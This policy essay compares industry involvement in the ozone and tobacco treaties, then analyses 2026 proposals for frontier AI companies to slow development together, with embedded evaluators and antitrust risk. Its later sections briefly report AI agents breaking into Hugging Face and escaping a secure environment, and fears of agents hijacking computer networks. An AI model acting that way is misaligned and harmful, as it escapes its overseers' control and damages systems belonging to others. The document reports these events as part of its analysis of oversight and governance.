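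## Ozone and tobacco: an industry consulted and an industry excluded

Chemical companies lost few sales to the Chemical Weapons Convention because they had already stopped making poison gas. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 affected some of the same companies more, because it required cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which they still sold for use in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, also limits a product on sale. Companies can't join either treaty, but governments consulted the CFC makers, while the tobacco convention requires its members to keep cigarette makers away from policy.

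### How DuPont came to support a limit

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California argued that the gases would drift into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone. DuPont promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. According to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale" that summer. DuPont also asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research.

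Consumers turned away from CFC aerosols before regulators acted. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its aerosols in 1975, other brands followed, and American regulators then phased out most aerosol uses. European governments refused to go as far, so European producers kept their aerosol business. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts the loss to American producers at about 20% of the global market. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The threat of regulation soon faded under the Reagan administration, and DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes.

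Pressure to regulate CFCs returned after British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. By mid-1986 EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Two DuPont scientists ran their own models that June and found that continued growth in production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The Alliance endorsed international limits in August or September (accounts differ). DuPont then sent out a statement on 26 September supporting a United Nations protocol to limit worldwide emissions. The company said that substitutes could reach the market in about five years if companies had an incentive to make them.

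DuPont had in mind something close to a freeze. The American negotiators wanted to eliminate CFCs, and the treaty governments adopted in September 1987 required a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. In the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, a DuPont spokeswoman said that the cuts were unnecessary and that substitutes were five to seven years away.

Three senators had written to remind DuPont of its old promise, but early in March 1988 its chairman was still saying that the company would not stop making CFCs. Then an international scientific panel reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% over parts of the United States and Europe since 1969. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs, though the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988) noted that the company gave no end date.

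### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said that it had followed the science, and its behaviour partly fits that claim. In 1986 it asked for a limit on growth after its own models had shown that growth was dangerous, and its 1988 decision came within days of the panel's report. But the measurements that firmly tied chlorine to the ozone hole came after the treaty was signed, so in 1986 the company was reacting to a risk that others in the industry still disputed.

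A second explanation for the industry's support of a treaty is that it feared American law. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont's environmental manager and the head of the Alliance both expected strict domestic regulation unless the industry acted. They had already seen Washington regulate aerosols alone. A treaty would bind their European competitors too, and it would probably be milder than an American law.

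Maxwell and Briscoe give the most weight to a third motive, the profits DuPont expected from substitutes. The most common CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. Their replacements would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the laboratories to develop them. Customers would accept the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would not switch while the cheaper CFCs were still on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on government limits on CFCs. Dialogue Earth adds that DuPont had patented a process for making a leading substitute in 1980, and that the head of its CFC division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market".

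Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone treaty, rejects the idea that ready substitutes made the treaty possible. In a reply printed by Grist (2011), he explains that chemists had identified plausible molecules in the 1970s, but that DuPont had said they would cost at least twice as much and need ten years of work. The company repeated this at an EPA workshop in 1986, having done no research in between. The breakthroughs began in early 1988, after the threat of regulation had prompted the work. Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article, apparently one that Maxwell co-wrote, which relied on interviews with executives at DuPont's British rival, ICI.

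The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 article describes DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited, and Parson accepts that the candidates were known. A former lobbyist for the car-repair trade, quoted anonymously in *lost in ozone again* (2011), recalled that everyone expected substitutes to be more expensive and slightly worse, but good enough. The two accounts disagree about whether the prospect of such substitutes drove DuPont's decision.

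The sequence of events supports Parson's account of the 50% cut. A company confident of winning the market for substitutes should have welcomed deep cuts, yet DuPont fought them until after the treaty was signed. Its research spending also supports that account, though less clearly. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and decided to revive the programme in 1986, before the treaty. After the signing, it raised its spending to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Expected profit better explains why DuPont could accept a freeze, since it could see a way to stay in business afterwards.

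Fear of liability may also have been a motive. A company that kept selling a product after accepting that it might cause skin cancer could expect lawsuits, and the 1975 promise would have looked bad in court. But neither Parson's reply nor Maxwell and Briscoe's article gives this as a reason, so this is a guess.

Whatever its reasons, DuPont's shift divided the industry. France's Atochem opposed the treaty to the end of the talks, but producers were no longer united in telling governments that any limit was impossible.

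### Trade limits and company engineers

*Lessons from Ozone* (2026) attributes the treaty's success to binding obligations that differed between countries, a fund to pass on technology, and trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

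Like the export limits in the chemical weapons treaty, these rules gave governments a reason to join. They also protected companies that complied, because a competitor could not move its factory to a non-member country and sell to members from there. This protection mattered to DuPont, whose support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that the terms would give European producers no advantage.

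Poorer countries needed a different incentive. They used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, but their use was growing fast, and they objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. In London in 1990, governments set up a fund to help them and agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The governments rejected compulsory licensing, so DuPont and its rivals kept control of their new technology. Every country has since joined the treaty. The old CFC lobby, renamed the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, welcomed this in 2014.

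The treaty also required regular reviews, for which the UN's environment programme set up expert panels in 1988 (UNEP's *Assessment Panels*). The panel on technology relied on company engineers. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Parson, Issues in Science and Technology) explains why the success of this approach was surprising. A company has little reason to lend its best people to regulators who want to restrict it. Two American studies in 1979 had drawn on industry experts, and one concluded that the country could cut its CFC use by at most 25%, the other by at most 50%.

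The panel avoided that result in several ways:

- Its organisers drew mainly on companies that used CFCs, such as makers of refrigerators and electronics, and shut out experts from the CFC producers until 1990.
- They formed a separate group for each use, and chose members who knew the same subject but had different commercial interests, so that they would notice each other's exaggerations.
- Members had protection from antitrust law, which let competitors work on the same problem together.
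- The work helped the companies themselves, because they faced a 50% cut and did not yet know how to manage it.

The last of these mattered most. Parson found that where companies thought they could still block a limit, they sent few serious people and the reports were weak. The engineers were useful because governments had already decided on a cut and were asking only how to make it. The engineers often reported that industry could go faster than the treaty required, and governments repeatedly tightened the limits. Within 15 years, the world had cut its ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) puts the eventual fall in production at 99%.

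Relying on companies had drawbacks. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, Falkner notes, so the chemical industry largely determined what they thought was feasible. It favoured close relatives of CFCs that its customers could adopt easily. Scientists warned in 1988 that one of these, HCFC-22, might itself prove unacceptable, but officials in North America and Europe mostly ignored them. Another group, the HFCs, did not deplete the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty again in 2016 to reduce them.

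### Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention

Formal talks on the tobacco convention opened in October 2000. The World Health Assembly adopted the text in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. It commits members to measures such as higher taxes, large health warnings, smoke-free public places and limits on advertising.

Article 5.3 requires members, within the limits of their own law, to shield their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". The article does not explain how. In November 2008 the members adopted detailed guidance, WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which begins from the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". It gives governments much more specific advice:

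| Subject | What the guidelines recommend |
|---|---|
| Meetings | Deal with the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. |
| Voluntary agreements | Do not accept or endorse them, and do not accept draft laws that the industry offers. |
| Delegations | Do not send anyone employed by the industry to the convention's meetings. |
| Officials | Disclose past and planned jobs in the industry, and sell any stake in it. |
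| State-owned companies | Treat them like any other tobacco company, and separate the officials who manage them from those who set health policy. |

The guidelines have less legal force than the article. They encourage governments to follow them as far as national law allows. But the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) argues that members must take them into account when interpreting the convention, because members have a duty to carry it out in good faith.

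The ban on industry delegates came five years after governments finished the tobacco treaty. Cigarette companies had no seat in the negotiations, but they spoke at public hearings and lobbied governments freely. The treaty therefore shows that governments can reach an agreement against an industry's wishes, but it is weaker evidence of how formally excluding an industry would affect the talks.

### What the companies' files revealed

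Governments had unusually good evidence for distrusting the tobacco industry, because lawsuits in the United States had forced companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 2001 the World Health Assembly cited an expert committee's finding, based on such documents, that the industry had worked for years to subvert the role of governments and the WHO. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document from a large company in Britain. The document showed that companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work, and promoted them to prevent real regulation and gain access to ministers.

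The files also cover the treaty talks. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 4,500 documents, with most of the relevant ones coming from British American Tobacco (BAT). It found that companies looked for governments that might weaken the text and, after heavy lobbying, came to regard the German, Spanish, Turkish and Russian delegations as their most useful allies. Russia and Turkey later opposed giving the convention precedence over trade agreements.

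BAT worried about the speed of the talks and discussed with its competitors how to slow them. The companies encouraged delegations to ask for more time, more evidence and a study of the economic effects. They also tried to bring trade and finance ministries into the talks alongside health ministries. They did much of this through other organisations. A BAT manager wrote that an association of tobacco growers was supposed to work for the company "at extreme arms length", but that BAT should be in control.

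Weishaar and colleagues conclude that these efforts may not have substantially weakened the treaty. The efforts did more damage in particular countries. In Argentina, the local industry secured two resolutions against any treaty that would regulate tobacco there. Argentina signed the convention in 2003 but had still not ratified it when they wrote. Company documents are better evidence of what lobbyists wanted than of what they achieved, because lobbyists had an incentive to tell head office that they had changed a delegation's position.

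### When the government owns the company

A rule that keeps companies out of negotiations works poorly if the government shares their interests, because its delegates can represent those interests themselves. Japan's finance ministry has influence over Japan Tobacco, in which the state holds about 30%, and a 1984 law commits the country to the sound growth of its tobacco industry. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China* reports that the finance ministry had nobody at the first two negotiating sessions. By the sixth, it had as many people in the 20-member Japanese delegation as the health ministry did.

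Japan was among the first countries to ratify the convention, in June 2004. But *Survey Methods of the 2018 International Tobacco Control (ITC) Japan Survey* reports that Japan had not adopted any of the convention's main policies at the highest level, and gives the state's shareholding as the likely reason. Smoking was still legal in most indoor public places. China's ties to the industry are even closer, since its dominant cigarette company is a state monopoly.

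Nearly every country has joined the convention, with 180 having ratified it by February 2020, but it has not ended the industry's influence. The United States, home of Philip Morris, signed but never ratified it. According to a WHO handbook, reports of industry interference have increased since governments agreed on the treaty, though closer monitoring may explain some of the rise. *Looking back and planning ahead* found that members of New Zealand's governing coalition regularly repeated the industry's arguments when they repealed a strict tobacco law, whether or not they knew where the arguments came from.

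The tobacco convention's effect on smoking is harder to measure than the ozone treaty's effect, because members choose how strongly to apply most of the measures and many had begun applying them before they joined. Cohen, Myers and Ahluwalia (2023) defended the convention in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Learnings* against critics who had used it as a lesson for a pandemic treaty. They are experienced but not neutral, since Myers used to lead the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

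### Which treaty was faster

| | Ozone | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's position during the talks | Leading American producers accepted a freeze but opposed deeper cuts | Companies opposed the treaty, though Philip Morris professed sympathy |
| Formal talks | December 1986 to September 1987, about nine months | October 2000 to May 2003, 31 months |
| Adoption to entry into force | 15 months | 21 months |

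The ozone talks were more than three times as fast as the tobacco talks, and the change in DuPont's position probably helped. ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, credits the involvement of industry representatives and contrasts it with the slow climate negotiations, which it says were left to governments. But the ozone treaty was also simpler. It covered a few chemicals made by a few companies, and only 24 countries signed it at first.

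The chemical companies had access to regulators long before they became helpful. DuPont had spoken regularly to regulators since 1974, and for 12 years it mostly used those conversations to argue for delay. It became helpful once it feared American law and could see a future without CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reports that the EPA saved time by proposing rules that copied the treaty's limits before the Senate had ratified the treaty.

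Excluding the tobacco industry does not seem to have delayed ratification much. The tobacco convention took effect in less than half the 51 months that the Chemical Weapons Convention took with the chemical industry's support, although the tobacco convention required only 40 ratifications rather than 65. The tobacco companies' opposition was a greater obstacle afterwards, when governments had to pass and keep the laws that the treaty called for.

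### How far AI resembles CFCs

Frontier AI companies, like CFC makers, are few and sell something useful. But CFCs were a low-profit product for DuPont, a large and diversified company, while a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI earns almost all its revenue from its models. A cap would therefore threaten it far more than the Montreal Protocol threatened DuPont.

According to Parson's history, governments agreed to cut CFCs before anyone had proved the alternatives, but chemists knew what they were looking for. Chlorine did the damage, and other molecules could cool a refrigerator with less of it or none. With AI, the same ability can be both the benefit and the danger. A model that is better at designing medicines may also be better at designing toxins, and no one has a candidate replacement that would do all the useful work of a more capable model without the risk. A cap might encourage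 companies to develop safer designs or specialised tools, but negotiators could not tell users to expect an equivalent product in five years.

Users of AI would also behave differently from users of CFCs. Electronics companies had no attachment to CFCs and quickly switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them. A software company that relies on AI would have no similar reason to help governments restrict the next model. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) calls the ozone case "remarkably particular", and users' willingness to give up the product is one feature of it that the AI case lacks.

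The fear of national law would transfer to AI much better. American CFC producers wanted a treaty partly because their own government had restricted them while their European competitors carried on. If Congress capped training in the United States, American AI companies would have the same reason to demand that China accept the cap too. They have little to fear now, since even New York and California dropped their proposed restrictions on releasing dangerous models.

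### How far AI resembles tobacco

The WHO's case for excluding tobacco companies depends on the fact that cigarettes are addictive and cause disease when used as intended. An AI company has a conflict of interest over a cap, but its interests and the public's are not necessarily irreconcilable, since its staff would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else. Governments also need more help from AI companies than from tobacco companies. A finance ministry can raise tobacco taxes without the industry's help, but inspectors at a data centre would have to understand how the company trains its models.

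Some of the guidelines would still suit an AI treaty. Governments could publish their meetings with companies, keep company staff off their delegations and require officials to disclose jobs in the industry. The rule against voluntary agreements would be a bigger change, since it would have stopped Britain and South Korea from announcing the Seoul commitments. A narrower version would let governments accept companies' pledges but not treat them as a substitute for law.

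Japan's experience suggests that rules about company staff would not be enough. A defence ministry that depends on frontier models could argue against a cap as forcefully as any developer, and it would be entitled to join the delegation.

Some AI companies ask for limits, but this only partly sets them apart from tobacco companies. Philip Morris publicly stressed its common ground with the WHO while looking for allies who could oppose the tobacco convention more aggressively than it could. An internal presentation from 1999, quoted in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions. The company also supported the 2009 law that let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. *Compromise or Capitulation?* objects that this law stopped states from setting their own product standards, a restriction the industry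 had long wanted.

DuPont's case is less cynical than the tobacco companies' and perhaps more relevant. DuPont sincerely accepted a limit in 1986, then spent the next year fighting the one that governments chose. Governments therefore learn little from an AI company's call for restraint until the company names the cap it would accept and the date on which it would comply. They could also ask to see what its lobbyists are telling legislators in the meantime, which took years of litigation to find out in the case of tobacco.

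## The 2026 proposal that AI companies slow down together

DuPont supported a treaty on CFCs once it expected the treaty to bind its European competitors too. In 2026 several frontier AI companies took a similar position on slowing AI development. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down if its competitors verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for the whole industry, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the same day. Less than a week later, subscribers sued all four companies under American antitrust law.

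### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in early June, describes how much of its AI development the company had handed to AI. Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic had not reached that point, but by May its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and a newer model reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude remained much weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic conceded that progress might flatten out, though it thought this unlikely.

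The essay closed with an offer from Anthropic, which said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic thought a pause by one company would only change which company was in front. A useful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

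The proposal went further than Anthropic's February safety policy, which made no specific promise about what the company would do in a close race with a careless competitor. But no pause would begin until someone built a way to verify it, and the condition about several countries probably meant Chinese developers had to join.

OpenAI took a different position that week, arguing in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide how fast AI advances.

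### The July statement

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

A week later, staff of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the few-sentence appeal to the American government that more than 1,200 of them signed. The signatories wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing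 automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down in case it became necessary, as Nolan (2026) emphasised in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from the first evening of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. That was nearly 10% of Anthropic's workforce and about 2% of Google's. Many signatories were senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI company seems to have signed.

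The statement's cautious wording drew praise and criticism. thezvi thought it meant that people with different views on how dangerous AI was and whether it was time to slow down could all sign. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that it understated the danger of human extinction. The wording also made the statement easy to sign, because it asked the government to act and committed no company to anything. On 4 August, Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it in *STATEMENT* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). By then it had more than 1,300 signatures.

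A month later, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) went further and urged the companies themselves to coordinate their pace.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. In it, he gives two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should advance. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

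The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, and no company paused. Amodei thinks that call made little sense at the time, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception or loss of control by studying them. He believes current models are good subjects for that research, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

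The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei accepts that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

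This sequence removed a difficulty in the June offer, because Anthropic no longer had to wait for a verification system before acting. It could admit evaluators on its own and begin coordinating with American rivals before China agreed.

But Amodei was also asking for less. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By November he called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Governments that wanted a fixed cap on training, like the one in the MIRI draft, could not count on his support.

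It is also unclear how much slower he wants development to be. If critical capabilities were two years away at the present pace, delaying them by one year would mean working at two-thirds of that pace, and delaying them by two years would mean working at half. Either would be a large slowdown for a company that depends on selling better models.

Another problem with the third step is that Amodei wants pacing to preserve the American lead. His second essay calls for both talks with China and firm controls on chip exports. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington will have to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Promising American companies that they will keep their lead might therefore make them more willing to sign and China less willing.

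### Evaluators inside the companies

The first step is the most developed part of the plan. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models behave. Amodei wants them to examine the training process as well as finished models. He names the evaluation group METR as a possible evaluator and compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

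This could supply much of the verification that Anthropic had asked for in June. In the earlier example of a secret training run, the company's engineers probably knew about the breach. An evaluator who worked in the same building and could read internal messages would be much more likely to notice it than an inspector who visited once a month. Competitors might also rather admit a trusted evaluator than open their research to each other.

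Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, a company that has admitted evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they see or end the arrangement, unless a law or contract provides otherwise. It would be most tempted to do so when they found something embarrassing. Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, which would fix this problem in the United States. Chinese officials, however, would have little reason to rely on reports from an American organisation that an American company had invited in, so a treaty would need evaluators whom both governments accepted.

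### Who agreed

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace. However, their executives did not all support the same thing. The positions below are from Huamani's survey of their statements.

| Executive | Position on a joint slowdown | What he offered or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In favour. Progress should be slower than it could be, but still rapid. | OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. |
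| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | In favour. He wrote that "Dario is right". | Competitors should have a week or two to test each other's new models. |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | In favour of the direction, with details still to settle | A standards body, probably paid for by the industry, to test models for national security risks |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing", but a handful of companies should not control it | He liked the idea of embedded evaluators. |
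| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each company should make its own models safe. |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against, and against new laws | Each company should pace itself. |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had made a specific commitment, and it concerned outside access rather than speed. Nobody named a limit, a date or a way of measuring progress. Under Musk's idea, a rival could find real faults, since it has the skill and the motive to look for them. It could also delay a competitor's product by raising doubts about it.

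Zuckerberg argued that companies already have good reason to be careful because they face large liabilities if their models cause harm. That may be true of harms for which a customer or victim can sue, but it is less persuasive for a catastrophe, whose costs could far exceed what the company is worth. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down despite his refusal, they would lose customers to Meta and the world would gain less time.

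Critics outside the industry asked why companies should decide the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed at that moment might have protected its lead. Amodei's concern may still be genuine, as Karpf allows, but Anthropic's stake in the outcome is a reason for someone other than the leading company to choose the limits.

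The American government was hostile at first. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By the end of November the White House had softened its position somewhat, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

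### What had happened by December

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes five principles for a law and describes what Anthropic was already doing. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises the measures:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic had done alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published risk reports |
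| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | Paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Begun working with evaluators |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model can help to improve the next one | Adopted a wait of 14 days |
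| Pacing | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January |

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, after dozens who had already moved.

The speed limit is the most original item, because it targets the feedback loop that Amodei fears. During the wait, a company could still train a new model, sell it and use it for safety research, but could not use it to make the next model more capable. How much this slows a company depends on how often it produces a better model. If it does so every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave its capability researchers without the newest model about 16% of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would never have the newest model. Their work would slow by much less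 than the share of time they spend without it, because they could still use the previous one.

A speed limit also requires someone to define when a model is "significantly more capable" and which research counts as making future models better. A company could describe much of its capability research as security work. On-site evaluators could catch the obvious cases, but an inspector who counted chips could not tell the two kinds of work apart.

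Anthropic's delay is a real disadvantage in a race where, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is short compared with the year or two he hopes to gain, since almost nine six-week delays would add up to one year. He calls the measures experiments, so the company can end them. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons and these investors already knew the company's views.

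OpenAI also slowed down for its own reasons. It paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. In late September, according to a Fortune headline, it said that its agents had escaped a secure environment again and that it was pausing for a second time. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new way to measure capability, which could help competitors compare their pace.

All of these measures were decisions by one company about its own models. Eleven weeks after four rivals endorsed a joint slowdown in an afternoon and an evening, Anthropic had begun the step that needed no one else's agreement, but the companies had announced no common limit. Competition and the law partly explain the lack of a common limit.

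### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal in themselves, or *per se*, even if the companies had a good motive. Felstead warns that a court could easily see a joint pause in AI development as an agreement to limit output.

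The Supreme Court explained the rule against competitors agreeing to limit output in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football. It made an exception because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restrictions, and it struck down the television plan only after weighing its effects. AI companies would struggle to use that exception, since they already produce models without such agreements.

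Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the statute's basic policy. It held that the engineers could not defend their agreement by claiming that competition harmed the public, because Congress had already decided otherwise.

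An AI company would be making a very similar argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic because the dangers of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not the company's customers. The harm to non-customers does not distinguish the cases very well, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the danger is a stronger reason, but a company would have to persuade a judge that the danger was real, probably against expert witnesses who said it was not.

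A successful plaintiff can recover three times the loss. Suppose that ten million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that a slowdown reduced the value of a year's subscription by 10%. The customers would have lost $240 million, and the damages would be $720 million. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about a week, so it could afford to lose such a case. Years of litigation and further suits by states and other customers would be more worrying. Violations of section 1 can also be crimes.

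### The features that make a pause work

Felstead applies these rules to the most detailed design for a joint pause, by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Their scheme starts from tests rather than a date or a fixed cap:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
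4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

Suppose an OpenAI model proves able to attack power grids without help. OpenAI stops developing it and tells Anthropic and Google, which stop work on models of similar strength even though neither has failed a test. Their stopping makes the pause useful because OpenAI loses less by stopping and has less reason to hide the result. It also creates the legal problem, because two competitors have reduced their output in response to another company's test.

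The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each company decides alone whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A written contract to pause together carries the most risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but the contracts would still together restrain all the companies.

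| Feature | How it helps the pause | What it gives a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| A binding commitment | Companies can plan on the others stopping | Proof that they agreed |
| A duty to notify the others | Everyone stops before a rival gets ahead | A record of competitors telling each other about unreleased products |
| Verification | No company has to trust another's word | Evidence that each company knew the others were keeping the agreement |
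| Penalties for leaving | Cheating costs more | Proof that the companies were not free to compete |

A company that wanted to avoid antitrust liability would remove these features, leaving only a public statement that it hoped other companies would be careful too. The Seoul commitments are close to that. They created little antitrust risk because each company set its own thresholds, but for the same reason they did little to restrain the companies.

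Embedded evaluators are on the safe side of this line as long as each team reports on only one company. If a report from inside OpenAI automatically stopped work at Anthropic, the evaluators would become the common auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Conditional policies are harder to classify. Anthropic can announce on its own that it will slow down if its rivals do, but if all the companies announce the same policy and then slow down, a court might infer that they had made and accepted an offer in public.

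### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in a federal court in northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies largely made their agreement to slow down on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly answered Amodei's essay, and that a slower pace would make the subscriptions less valuable.

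Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint also uses the July statement as evidence. The plaintiffs point to its remark about the pressure on companies not to slow down alone. They accept that any company may decide on its own to slow down, but object to rivals taking a "shortcut" by restraining themselves together. They do not oppose companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

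Their distinction between petitioning and agreeing follows settled American law, which generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act, even when they want a law that would reduce competition. The July statement is therefore weak evidence, since its signatories were asking Washington to act. The September exchange is more useful to the plaintiffs. Amodei had written that the government should issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption".

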